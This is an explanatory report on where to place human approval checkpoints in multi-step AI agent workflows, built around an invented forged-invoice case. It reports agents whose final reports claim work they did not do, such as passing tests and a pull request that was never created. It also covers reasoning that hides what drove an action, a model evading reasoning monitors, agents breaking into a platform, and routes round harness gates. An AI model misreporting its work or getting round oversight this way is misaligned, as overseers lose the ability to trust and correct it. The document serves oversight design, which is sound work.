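# Where to place human oversight checkpoints in multi-step AI agent workflows

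## Agent workflows, overseers and checkpoints

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, such as running commands, editing records or sending messages. A workflow is the whole sequence from a person's request, through the agent's actions, to its final report. Some of these actions move money, delete files or reach other people, so organisations that use agents usually want a person to approve at least a few of them beforehand. A human oversight checkpoint is a point where the workflow stops until a person decides whether to approve an action. Organisations have to choose where to put checkpoints because a workflow can run to hundreds of actions and a person can look closely at only some of them.

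The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports no consensus on the definition of an agent, but says that agents commonly plan and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with other national cyber agencies, lists an agent's parts as a language model, external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows.

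### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how these parts work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model, known as the harness, first assembles a prompt containing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The model cannot carry out the call itself, so the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call, and control returns to the user. One such turn can include hundreds of tool calls. The closing message may be the least important product, since a coding agent's main output is usually the files it has changed.

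*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, represents an agent system as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the actions take effect, and U the user or institution that delegates authority. The model proposes an action, the harness mediates it, and the environment changes. This sequence is useful for oversight because a check can be placed between proposal and execution. A proposed payment, for example, is only text until the harness acts on it.

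*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes harnesses that hold the agent's permissions, confine its actions to an isolated workspace, and cap the number of steps, the cost and the running time. They also keep records. In this report, a step is one action of the agent, usually one tool call with its result, and the log is the record of executed steps that the harness, not the agent, writes. The model's working context is a poor substitute for a log. When a conversation grows too long, for example, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, and the model continues from that list.

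A trace is the portion of the agent's steps, reasoning and results that reaches a particular overseer. It might be the full log or a two-line summary. (Usage varies; Zhou and colleagues use "execution traces" for records that link each action to its causes, regardless of who reads them.) A sub-agent is an agent to which another agent hands part of its task. It runs its own loop of steps and often returns only its conclusion to the agent that called it.

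### An invented example: paying an invoice

The following case is invented. An employee in a company's finance department asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice that has arrived by e-mail. The agent

1. reads the e-mail;
2. opens the attached invoice;
3. writes a plan;
4. looks up the supplier in the accounting system;
5. hands the purchase-order check to a sub-agent;
6. changes the supplier's stored bank details to those on the invoice;
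7. drafts the payment;
8. submits the payment to the bank;
9. e-mails a confirmation;
10. reports to the user.

The invoice is a forgery. Somebody has imitated a real supplier and put in a different account number.

Most of these steps only read or plan. Steps 6 to 9 are state-changing steps, which alter something outside the model (a supplier record, a draft, a bank balance, somebody's inbox). Hardly any of them looks suspicious alone, because companies do change banks and the accounting system lists the supplier as genuine. In step 8 the agent pays a known supplier at the account on file, but the payment is a theft because the agent overwrote the old account number in step 6.

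### Overseers and the people affected

An overseer is a person assigned to watch, approve or stop an agent. The invoice case has at least three overseers, and they need different things.

The user is the employee who asked for the payment. Before the run, users need to know what the agent can do. IMDA recommends telling them the range of its actions, its access to their data and whom to contact when it malfunctions. During the run, they need to hear about consequential decisions in terms they can understand, and afterwards they need a readable account of what happened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an OpenAI proposal for an action ledger, a list that lets users inspect the agent's actions without the delay of approving each one.

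An operator runs the agent on the organisation's behalf, typically for many users at once. Operators set permissions, and they need a way to halt a workflow and alerts that arrive while there is still time to respond. IMDA suggests alerts for events such as unauthorised access attempts and too many repeated tool calls within a set period. It also concedes that agents act at machine speed and generate large volumes of logs that are hard to extract useful information from in real time.

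The auditor reviews the workflow later, perhaps after months, and has to reconstruct events from the record. This requires a tamper-protected log of inputs and of tool calls with their parameters and results. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic recording of events over the lifetime of high-risk AI systems. Even a complete log can be hard to understand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes auditability, the capacity to reconstruct what an agent did, from legibility, the capacity to understand it. An auditor with time to study the log can work with auditability alone, but a user with only a minute needs legibility.

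The real supplier neither delegated work to the agent nor oversees it, but the agent has overwritten the supplier's bank details, and the next payment it is owed may go to a thief. Zhu and Cai distinguish such affected parties from both the delegator and the operator, and argue that they need notice, a way to contest what happened, and a remedy. Article 86 of the AI Act gives some affected people a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision. In this case the supplier also knows the one fact that would expose the forgery, its true account number, but none of the ten steps includes checking with it.

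The phrase "human in the loop" obscures these differences. Zhu and Cai point out that it can refer to a person who sets the goal, approves a plan, confirms a transaction, watches a stream of actions, inspects the result or investigates an incident, and that people in these roles have different information. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a later tool call, and an operator who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. In the invoice case, a user who approves the plan at step 3 might read "verify supplier, check order, pay" and see nothing wrong. An operator who watches step 6 sees the new account number but has no particular reason to doubt it.

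### Four conditions for a checkpoint

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human-in-the-loop checkpoint as a review point where execution pauses for human permission, clarification or other input. A pause is necessary, but many pauses provide no protection. An effective checkpoint meets four conditions: it comes before the action has consequences, the reviewer has evidence, the reviewer can stop the action, and the agent cannot bypass the checkpoint.

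Timing is the simplest of these to state. Zhu and Cai write that if an agent asks after it has already committed an irreversible action, the exchange is "notification rather than control". A question to the user after step 8 therefore comes too late. The right moment to ask is less obvious for step 6, because a changed supplier record does no damage until a payment uses it, and that payment could belong to a different workflow.

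Giving reviewers the evidence they need is difficult. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on the design of approvals, observes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Step 8 is an example. The prompt "Pay this supplier at the account on file?" is accurate but useless, because the reviewer would have to know that the account was added seconds earlier from the invoice itself. More data does not necessarily help. IMDA advises short, clear requests instead of long logs or raw data. The 2026 paper also cites work on "approval laundering", in which the user approves one action and the system executes another.

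*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for connecting agents to business software, addresses that last danger. When a call needs approval, the system saves the complete call, including the tool's name, the parameters and a risk assessment. It then sends a request to the designated approver and suspends that chain of execution. If the approver accepts, the system restores the saved call and resumes from the same point, so the parameters cannot change between approval and execution. If the approver refuses, the system returns their reasons to the agent. The design does not ensure that the approver saw enough to decide well.

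The third condition, the power to stop the action, means that the person must be able to say no. Zhu and Cai want the person to be able to look at the evidence, reject or change the plan, halt the run, withdraw the agent's credentials and return the system to a safe condition. Luo and Leon-Garcia tested their prototype by running three sample applications 50 times each, and the runs paused for human review an average of 1.3, 4.3 and 9.3 times, respectively. A script approved every request so that the runs could finish unattended. They state that the test demonstrates interception, routing and record-keeping, and does not evaluate human judgement. Under the third condition these pauses were not checkpoints, because the script could only approve. A person worn down by too many requests, a condition known as approval fatigue, may also approve nearly everything.

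Finally, the agent must be unable to bypass the checkpoint. A prompt instruction to ask before paying is not enough, because it works only if the model follows it. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, the runtime intercepts the action whatever the agent intends. They add that enforcement is comprehensive only if all relevant access to tools, data, other agents and outside services passes through that layer. In some runs, they deliberately showed every agent the descriptions of all tools but kept its permissions narrow. Over 25 such runs of each application, agents proposed 56, 45 and 86 out-of-bounds actions, and the runtime blocked them all. Luo and Leon-Garcia do not present these counts as a security evaluation, and the counts are little evidence of how the runtime would handle an agent that searches for gaps, but they do show why it is better to enforce checkpoints outside the model.

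Real harnesses have such gaps. According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides, and tools from other sources must enforce their own guardrails. Zhu and Cai describe a similar gap when an agent can use either a structured interface or an ordinary screen and mouse. If the checks cover only the structured interface, the agent can bypass them by using the screen. An approval gate on the accounting system's payment function would do little good if the invoice agent could also log in to the bank's website.

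### What is not a checkpoint

Several other controls resemble checkpoints, and organisations need most of them anyway. Each lacks at least one of the four conditions.

| Control | Before the consequence? | Does a reviewer have evidence? | Can a reviewer stop the action? | Can the agent go round it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | No | Yes, for later readers | No | Not if the harness records every route |
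| Notification | Sometimes | Usually a line or two | Only by reacting in time | Depends on what triggers it |
| Interrupt | Only if the overseer notices in time | Whatever the overseer happens to be watching | Yes | Not if the control sits outside the agent |
| Fixed permission rule | Yes | No reviewer takes part | No; the rule alone decides | Not if the harness enforces it on every route |
| Review after the fact | No | Often the fullest of all | No, only repair | Not if the log is complete |

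*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers. The agent performs routine, reversible actions immediately, and the system logs them. Medium-risk actions trigger a notification that does not block the agent, and the user has a brief window, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. Only the third tier is a checkpoint. The second comes close because a user at the screen can cancel the action before it takes effect, but silence counts as consent, so the action goes ahead even if the user is away.

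An interrupt is a stop that the overseer triggers while the agent is running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. An interrupt can give the overseer as much power to stop the agent as a checkpoint does, but it depends on somebody watching at the right moment and noticing the problem, whereas the workflow halts by itself at a checkpoint.

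Fixed permission rules are fast and consistent, but they don't account for context. A rule that blocks payments above €10,000 will allow a forged invoice for €9,000 and block a genuine one for €11,000. Rules can also refer an action to a person. The runtime that Luo and Leon-Garcia describe can allow a proposed action, block it, alter it (by removing confidential text, for example) or escalate it to a human. The first three responses are automatic, and escalation creates a checkpoint.

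A review after the agent acts can still serve as a checkpoint if the system holds back the effect of the action. What Zhou and colleagues call post-execution review includes cases in which a person inspects the results before the system commits them. For example, a coding agent can edit a separate copy of a program and submit the changes for approval. The draft payment at step 7 can be reviewed in the same way. When the effect becomes real therefore matters much more than when the agent finishes its work.

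A checkpoint also doesn't have to stop the whole agent. In *Agent-First Tool API*, a call that awaits approval is frozen while the agent continues with other tasks or plans alternatives. This is still a checkpoint on the frozen call, but the fourth condition matters more, because an agent that plans alternatives to a blocked payment might find one that no gate covers.

### In the loop, on the loop, and the problem of placement

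Checkpoints are a form of in-the-loop oversight, in which the workflow waits for a person. In on-the-loop oversight, the workflow runs while a person monitors it and can interrupt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both as forms of human oversight, along with batch review and AI-assisted oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to intervene or press a stop button. This is an on-the-loop power and does not by itself make any workflow wait for a person.

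IMDA sets out four levels of human involvement, which differ in how often the workflow waits for a person. At the first level, the person directs and approves every step. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, it needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. At the fourth, the person observes and may audit the actions afterwards. The invoice agent would have to stop at steps 6 and 8 under the second level. Under the third, it might not stop at all if the forger kept the payment below the set amount. Under the fourth, an operator would have only the time between steps 6 and 8, probably seconds, to notice the changed account and intervene.

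The first level may be the right choice for a short task with a great deal at stake, but it does not scale. Suppose the company pays 100 invoices a day and each takes ten steps. At 30 seconds each, the 1,000 approvals would take more than eight hours, probably longer than paying the invoices by hand. Zhu and Cai warn that confirming every action can eliminate the value of delegation. Luo and Leon-Garcia add that reviews get worse when requests become too frequent or reviewers are short of time, so the extra approvals may not improve safety.

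A single check at the end costs the company almost nothing, but it comes too late for the user to stop the payment. The agent pays the invoice at step 8, and the user only learns of it from the accurate report at step 10.

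## Which steps an overseer can see

The employee who reads the agent's report at step 10 has seen part of the workflow. It is hard to say how much, because "visible" can mean that the agent executed a step, the harness recorded it, an interface displayed it, or a person noticed it. Each of these can happen without the next. Noticing depends on human attention, which a later section covers. The other three depend on software, so an organisation can examine them before it delegates anything.

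At step 6, the agent overwrites the supplier's bank details. The harness logs the call with the new account number, but the user's screen shows only "Updated supplier record", so the user never sees the number, which is the detail that matters. If the accounting system responds by redirecting two other payments already waiting for the same supplier, the harness has no entry for those changes, because the agent made no call for them. The log and the screen can also show a payment that never happened, if the bank accepts the request at step 8 but rejects the payment an hour later.

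A step is hidden from an overseer if it does not reach them, even if a record of it exists somewhere. For example, the auditor can see the new account number, but the user cannot.

Even when an agent displays a step, it may have carried out a different one. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking a trip. In one run, the activity list showed "click July 4th" for the start date, while the screenshot showed 9 July selected. Such mismatches between described and executed actions were the most frequent agent error in the study. Whether users could catch them depended partly on the interface. Of the nine agent systems the researchers tried, some link every listed step to its screenshot, some embed the activity in a recording with a slider, and some offer only screenshot playback with no activity list.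 With playback alone, a user would see 9 July selected but have no "July 4th" entry to compare it with.

### What interfaces leave out, and why

Before it acts, a current model usually writes out intermediate reasoning, known as its chain of thought. Commercial developers seldom release this text. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw reasoning of its Claude models. Customers can request a summary written by a different model. By default, Claude Fable 5.2 and most other recent Claude models return only an empty text field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the customer's software passes back so that the model can continue. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which customers have to opt in even to summaries.

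Anthropic cites faster responses and preventing misuse as reasons for this. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, add that competitors could train their own models on the raw reasoning, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They propose limiting access to qualified third parties. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already received raw reasoning from developers under agreed terms. An operator using models from companies that withhold raw reasoning can put at most a summary into the trace. Models with downloadable weights expose their reasoning, which is one reason researchers often study them.

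The harness always has the exact arguments of a tool call, because it needs them to run the call, so the designer chooses whether to show them on the screen. Leaving them out is usually sensible, since a call to an accounting system might have twenty fields and nobody wants to read them all. But the forged account number in step 6 is an argument, and so are the recipient of an e-mail and the path of a deleted folder. A reviewer who sees only the tool's name therefore misses most of what they could object to.

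Sub-agents hide much of their work from an overseer. Anthropic's developer guide *Subagents in the SDK* describes this as deliberate, because it lets a sub-agent read dozens of files without filling the main agent's context. Only the sub-agent's final message reaches the main agent, which may summarise it before the user reads it. At step 5 of the invoice case, the sub-agent might open the purchase order, confirm the amount, and overlook that the order lists the supplier's old account number. If its final message is "order matches", neither the main agent nor the user learns of the discrepancy. The sub-agent's calls can still be recovered, since each message from inside it carries an identifier of the call that launched it, but someone has to write the software that collects and displays them.

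### Trajectory, surface and persisted state

Some effects appear on no screen at all. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a system that checks whether a computer-using agent, one that operates ordinary software by looking at the screen and clicking, has completed its task. They distinguish three views of the state of a task:

- The trajectory is the retained record of what the agent observed and attempted: screen images, actions and any recorded reasoning.
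- The surface is what the interface shows at the moment of checking, obtained from a new screenshot or a fresh reading of the interface's structure.
- The persisted state consists of files, databases and stored settings, which can hold effects that the interface does not show.

The trajectory, the surface and the saved file can differ even after a simple document edit. If the agent types new text but never saves it, the trajectory contains the typing and the surface shows the new text, but the file still holds the old version. An old screenshot is part of the trajectory, even if it looks like the surface.

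In the invoice case, the trajectory contains the call that changed the account number. The surface is the supplier's page, which shows the new number but perhaps no sign that it changed. The persisted state is the database record, which also holds only the new number unless the database keeps a history. Sun and colleagues note that a checker can compare the record with a copy from before the run, if one exists. An organisation that wants to see step 6 in the database therefore has to save the old record before the agent starts.

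Their system also labels evidence by its origin. A file read, a database query or a screen image taken after an action is "attested" evidence of the action's outcome. The agent's completion message is only "asserted" evidence, as is a screen image from before the action that shows what the agent was about to do. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look next, but it cannot by itself establish that the agent met a requirement.

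The experiments give some idea of how often a checker with a partial view misses failures. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, a model that judged runs from supplied observations in a single pass accepted 15.4% of the failed runs as successes. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, it accepted 27.9%. Automatically generated scripts that queried only the machine's state did about as well, accepting 16.9% and 25.9%. VeriCUA, which combines the views and decides what to inspect as it goes, accepted 7.7% and 13.9%. Part of this improvement comes from abstentions, which Sun and colleagues count as rejections. VeriCUA abstained on about a fifth of the runs. All the checks took place after the agent had finished, so in the invoice case they would help only if the agent stopped at the draft in step 7.

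### What agents' own reports contain

Many users give an agent a task, leave, and come back to read only the agent's own account of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much of the agent's work these accounts report. It used a public collection of 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 82.9% of the sessions.

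Each session can leave three records. The plan is what the agent wrote that it would do, in prose or a structured task list. The log is the sequence of tool calls. The self-report is the agent's final message. To compare them, the researchers sorted their contents into six types of action: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, organising work (task lists and sub-agents), and other. A language model extracted the individual intentions from the plans and claims from the reports.

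Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions matched by a claim ÷ all logged actions)

Mean omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions where it could be computed, so the average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

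Recoverability is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. The researchers gave each report to a model, asked it to list the types of action the report implied, and compared the list with the true log using an F1 score, which combines the share of listed types that were correct with the share of types in the log that were listed. Out of a maximum of 1, the mean score was 0.202 and the median was 0.143.

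Both numbers sound worse than they are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Because the method matches each claim to at most one action, a four-claim report on 59 actions can refer to no more than 7% of them, however candid it is. Likewise, a reader who correctly listed four action types would score about 0.13. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that any report must be shorter than its log. The figures still show that a reader cannot check the process from a typical report, and this is equally true when the work went well.

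The content of the claims is more worrying, because about a third assert an outcome, such as a fixed bug, and the agent's actions don't always support it. One agent reported "All tests pass" in a session where it had only run text searches over the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, although its log ended with a status check. A third agent announced a new pull request (a proposal to merge code) that it had never created. The invoice agent could do the same at step 10 by reporting that it had "verified the supplier" when it had only looked up a name.

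The study also tested whether reports drift toward the plan. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of how people use machines, argued in the 1980s that plans are resources for action, and that people reconstruct the appearance of having followed them afterwards. Agents that write down a plan, act, and then write a report make it possible to look for this at scale. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich define divergence as

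divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan

LCS (longest common subsequence) is the length of the longest series of steps that occurs in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence is 0 if the agent carried out every planned step in order, and 1 if it carried out none. Mean divergence over 2,646 sessions was 0.357. Divergence did not predict whether the developer later had to correct the code, so an agent that departs from its plan is not necessarily doing bad work.

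Divergence can also be zero when something unexpected happened, because the formula ignores extra steps. If the invoice agent's plan is "look up supplier, check order, draft payment, submit payment", the log contains all four steps in that order, so divergence is zero even though the log also includes a change to the bank details.

To measure the drift, the researchers calculated what share of the report's sequence fits inside the plan and subtracted the share that fits inside the log. The result, which they call the repair index, runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log. Over 2,327 sessions the median was zero, so the typical report was no closer to the plan than to the log. But the index rose with divergence (regression coefficient 0.771, 95% interval 0.648 to 0.895), and in the sessions with the highest divergence, reports resembled the abandoned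 plan more than the log.

This relationship is partly arithmetic. When divergence is zero, the log contains the entire plan in order, so a report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log, and the index cannot be positive. The evidence for a real drift comes from cases of high divergence, where reports matched the plan better even though the log, which is usually far longer, should have been easier for a short report to match. Controlling for the lengths of the three records hardly changed the coefficient. The cause is unknown, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich caution that the result does not show intent.

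They could not reliably measure how many claims in the reports were false. They used a language model to decide whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules could not settle, but when they coded 99 of these claims by hand, they agreed with the model only 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.185. The model judged 67% of the claims supported, compared with 36% in the hand coding. They therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support. The omission figure still holds as a minimum, because a lenient model can only increase the number of actions that seem to appear in a report. The step that extracted plans passed a separate check, with an F1 score of 0.814. All of these results concern coding agents, and those on drift cover only sessions in which the agent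 stated a plan.

### Whether written reasoning reveals what drives an action

If reports lack detail, an overseer might read the chain of thought. Researchers distinguish legible reasoning, which a person can follow, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the computation behind the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways legible reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification. It may need to produce the text to compute its answer, even though the words do not describe that computation. Or it may encode information in word choices that a reader would not notice.

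To test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer, researchers usually plant a hint in a question ("a professor thinks the answer is A") and check whether a model that switches to A mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran such tests on 12 open-weight models and found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. This matters for oversight because the answer is often all that a user receives. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites Young's range of faithfulness across models as 39.7% to 89.9%, and notes that training methods predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

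Agents take in most of their information through tools, so a hint in the question represents their situation poorly. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions that came with a cue about the user's preferences, such as their political leaning. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as an e-mail chain, from which the model had to infer the preference. Among answers that followed the cue, the study measured how often the reasoning recorded a decision to do so.

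On every model, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool or when the model had to infer it. The gap between cues in the user's message and cues in a tool result ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, and telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. A second judge model gave higher absolute rates but reproduced the pattern, so the comparison is more reliable than any single rate. The tasks involved giving opinions rather than making payments, and the experimenters wrote the tool call themselves. Still, the forged account number also reaches the invoice agent through a tool, in a document the agent opens, so a reviewer should not expect the reasoning to show that the agent accepted the number without checking it.

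Other findings are more favourable. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that editing the written reasoning of agents in a simple grid world strongly redirected the actions they preferred. But the preferences settled well before the reasoning ended, and the later text was less related to the choice. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which reviews earlier studies, cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. An agent probably needs to write out a plan to deceive somebody over many steps, but it can copy an account number from an invoice without writing out its reasoning.

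Monitoring a model's reasoning also has practical value. Davies and Bearman recount that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity had it been running. Such monitoring may become less dependable, however. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better than its predecessor at controlling its reasoning text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when instructed to. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden encoding, and in its other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the earlier model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also reported growing difficulty with their newest models, and none of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

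An overseer can reasonably stop an agent whose reasoning looks suspicious, but innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that the action is safe, especially if the overseer has only a summary of the reasoning.

### Whether a complete log makes an agent visible

The log avoids most of these problems because the agent does not write it. But a complete log shows an organisation everything its agents do only if several assumptions hold, and some of these are stronger than others.

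The log must contain every step. A harness can record every call that passes through it, but if one call starts a program that changes a thousand files, the log has only one entry. The redirected payments in the invoice case would leave no entry. An organisation can fill some of these gaps with records from the systems the agent touches, such as the accounting system's change history.

Log entries must also match what happened. A log of actions records only what the agent attempted, as VeriCUA's unsaved documents illustrate. Recording the result of each call helps, and reading back the file or database record afterwards helps more. Entries must be understandable too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich considered a second collection of agent runs that stored each step as a type of action and a pair of screen coordinates. Even a complete log of this kind could leave an auditor guessing which button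 the agent had pressed.

The weakest premise is that the log explains why the agent acted. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness and found that agents may still act when the experimenters withhold the decisive evidence. An overseer can tell from a log that an agent never obtained a certain record, but can't tell how much weight it gave to the records it did obtain. For example, the invoice agent's log shows that it opened the invoice and looked up the supplier, but not whether it compared the two account numbers.

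Nobody will read 59 entries for every task, but filters partly solve this problem. In the coding sessions, only 1,148 of the 355,942 calls, or 0.3%, matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as recursive deletion. That is about one for every five sessions, so a person could look at all of them. But a filter finds only what its designer thought of, and a list of dangerous commands would not include step 6, which is a routine record update.

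Privacy is a harder objection to answer, because a log that stores the full result of every call copies whatever the agent read. The cues in Gema and colleagues' experiment were e-mails, Slack messages, browsing history and personal notes, the kind of material a workplace agent opens. Keeping all of it for months creates a new store of sensitive data, and showing it to every overseer would expose one employee's correspondence to another. These risks are a good reason to restrict access and delete old entries, but a weak reason not to log at all. If the harness crudely redacts the log by masking all bank details, it also hides the change at step 6 from the auditor. It could instead record that the new number differs from the old one and came from the invoice, without displaying either number.

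That line would also be far more useful to the person approving step 8 than the full log. A good harness already has the information in its entries for steps 2, 4 and 6. But it can show the line on the approval screen only if somebody has worked out beforehand that those entries are relevant to the payment.

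## Methods for mapping visible and hidden steps

Somebody has to do that work before the agent runs, by drawing up a map of the workflow. A useful map lists what each overseer sees at every step, where a record exists, what the step changes and how long a person has to undo it. For the invoice agent, it might look like this:

| Step | What the user sees | Where a record exists | What it changes | Time limit for undoing it |
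|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the e-mail | "Reading e-mail" | Harness log | Nothing outside the model | None needed |
| 2. Open the invoice | The file's name | Harness log, with the forged account number | Nothing outside the model | None needed |
| 3. Write a plan | "Verify supplier, check order, pay" | Conversation history | Nothing outside the model | None needed |
| 4. Look up the supplier | "Supplier found" | Harness log, with the old account number | Nothing outside the model | None needed |
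| 5. Sub-agent checks the order | "Order matches" | The sub-agent's log entries, if somebody collects them | Nothing outside the model | None needed |
| 6. Change the bank details | "Updated supplier record" | Harness log; the accounting system's change history, if it keeps one | The stored account number and two other waiting payments | The next payment to this supplier |
| 7. Draft the payment | The supplier's name and the amount | Harness log; accounting system | Adds a draft | Step 8 |
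| 8. Submit the payment | "Payment submitted" | Harness log; the bank's records | The company's bank balance | The moment the bank executes it; after that, the company can only ask for the money back |
| 9. E-mail a confirmation | "Confirmation sent" | Harness log; mail server | The recipient's inbox | The moment of sending; a second e-mail can only correct the first |
| 10. Report to the user | The report | Conversation history | Nothing in the company's systems | None needed |

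Operators and auditors can open the records in the third column, but the real supplier sees none of them. Step 6 is notable because an employee can reverse it easily only until step 8, and nothing on the user's screen would prompt them to try.

Such a table is hard to fill in because an agent may not do what its designers intended, and a record of one run doesn't reliably predict what the agent will do in the next. The available methods use different sources of information and leave different cells blank.

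### Asking the people who built the agent

Yocco, in *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, describes the decision node audit. Designers, product managers, the engineers who built the system and a subject expert, such as a lawyer for a tool that reads contracts, draw every step on a whiteboard, from the user's first action to the final result. They mark each point where the system makes a best guess instead of following a fixed rule, and an engineer explains what the system compares there. The team sorts these points by impact and reversibility, decides which to display, and writes a message for each. The main product is a spreadsheet that pairs technical events with the words on the user's screen.

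The sorting matters because most events aren't worth showing. At an insurer that Yocco calls Meridian, the software logged more than 50 events for each claim. The team hid a routine server check but displayed the comparison between the repair estimate and the car's market value, which affects the payout. To find gaps in the map, Yocco also has users think aloud as they watch the agent, and notes the time whenever they ask something like "Wait, why did it do that?" Sometimes the team can't display a step because the software gives only a "working" status, so an engineer has to add a signal for that step.

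The audit would probably miss step 6 of the invoice case, because the team searches for guesses, and copying an account number from an invoice into a record doesn't look like one. They might mark step 4, where the agent decides which supplier the invoice belongs to, so the screen would show "Matching invoice to supplier" but not the change to the bank details. Yocco's examples are also mostly pipelines with a few scored comparisons in known places. In an agent loop, the model chooses every next step, usually without a confidence score, so the team would have to mark nearly every step or find another criterion.

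The sorting can also go wrong. Yocco's table lists archiving an e-mail as irreversible and sending a draft to a client as reversible, but in most e-mail systems the opposite is true. A team should therefore test each undo before relying on it.

Yocco judges the result largely by whether users feel more confident, and gives no figures. Meridian's customers regained confidence when the screen began to describe the analysis, although only the interface had changed. That added confidence can weaken oversight, because users who have more trust in a wrong result are less likely to catch it. Many users also don't see live messages. Yocco's *Practical Interface Patterns For AI Transparency (Part 2)* describes insurance underwriters who produce fifty quotes a day, switch to another tab while the system works and return only for the result. A map should therefore separate what appears briefly on the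 screen from what the user can still open afterwards.

Service designers use a similar exercise, the service blueprint. MITRE's *Service Blueprint* describes it as a way to connect what users experience ("frontstage") with the work behind the scenes ("backstage"), and suggests at least five participants and an hour or more. A line of visibility separates the two areas. The essay *AI Design is Service Design* applies this line to agents and finds that it fits imperfectly, because both agents and people can work on either side of it. A blueprint would also need separate lines for users and auditors, since they see different things.

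### Working backwards from the harm

In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards that could lead to those losses, then the control actions that could create the hazards. A control action can be unsafe in four ways: it is missing when needed, it causes harm when taken, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. For each unsafe control action, analysts write a constraint to prevent it.

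*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model to assist with safety analysis. The analysis covers the model, the layer that validates its output, the gate that exports reports and the engineer on call. The hazards it identifies include a model call that is never logged, which is a hidden step, and a report e-mailed with unresolved validation errors, which could call for a checkpoint.

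For the invoice agent, the analysts might name "money goes to a thief" as a loss, then work out how a payment to a genuine supplier could reach the wrong account. One obvious way is that somebody changed the account details beforehand, which leads the analysts to step 6 even though nothing about it looks uncertain. The same four categories apply to the approval, which could be missing, rest on a false account number, arrive after step 8, or remain valid for later payments after the details have changed.

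STPA takes a lot of work, and analysts can trace only the losses they think to name. A team that lists theft but not disclosure of confidential information might never examine what the agent writes in its confirmation at step 9.

### Reading the workflow's definition

Some workflows exist as files before they run, so a program can read their steps without running them. The automation platform n8n, for example, stores each workflow as a graph of connected nodes, such as "call a model", "check a condition" or "send an e-mail". *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) applies this method to 6,003 public n8n workflows that use language models.

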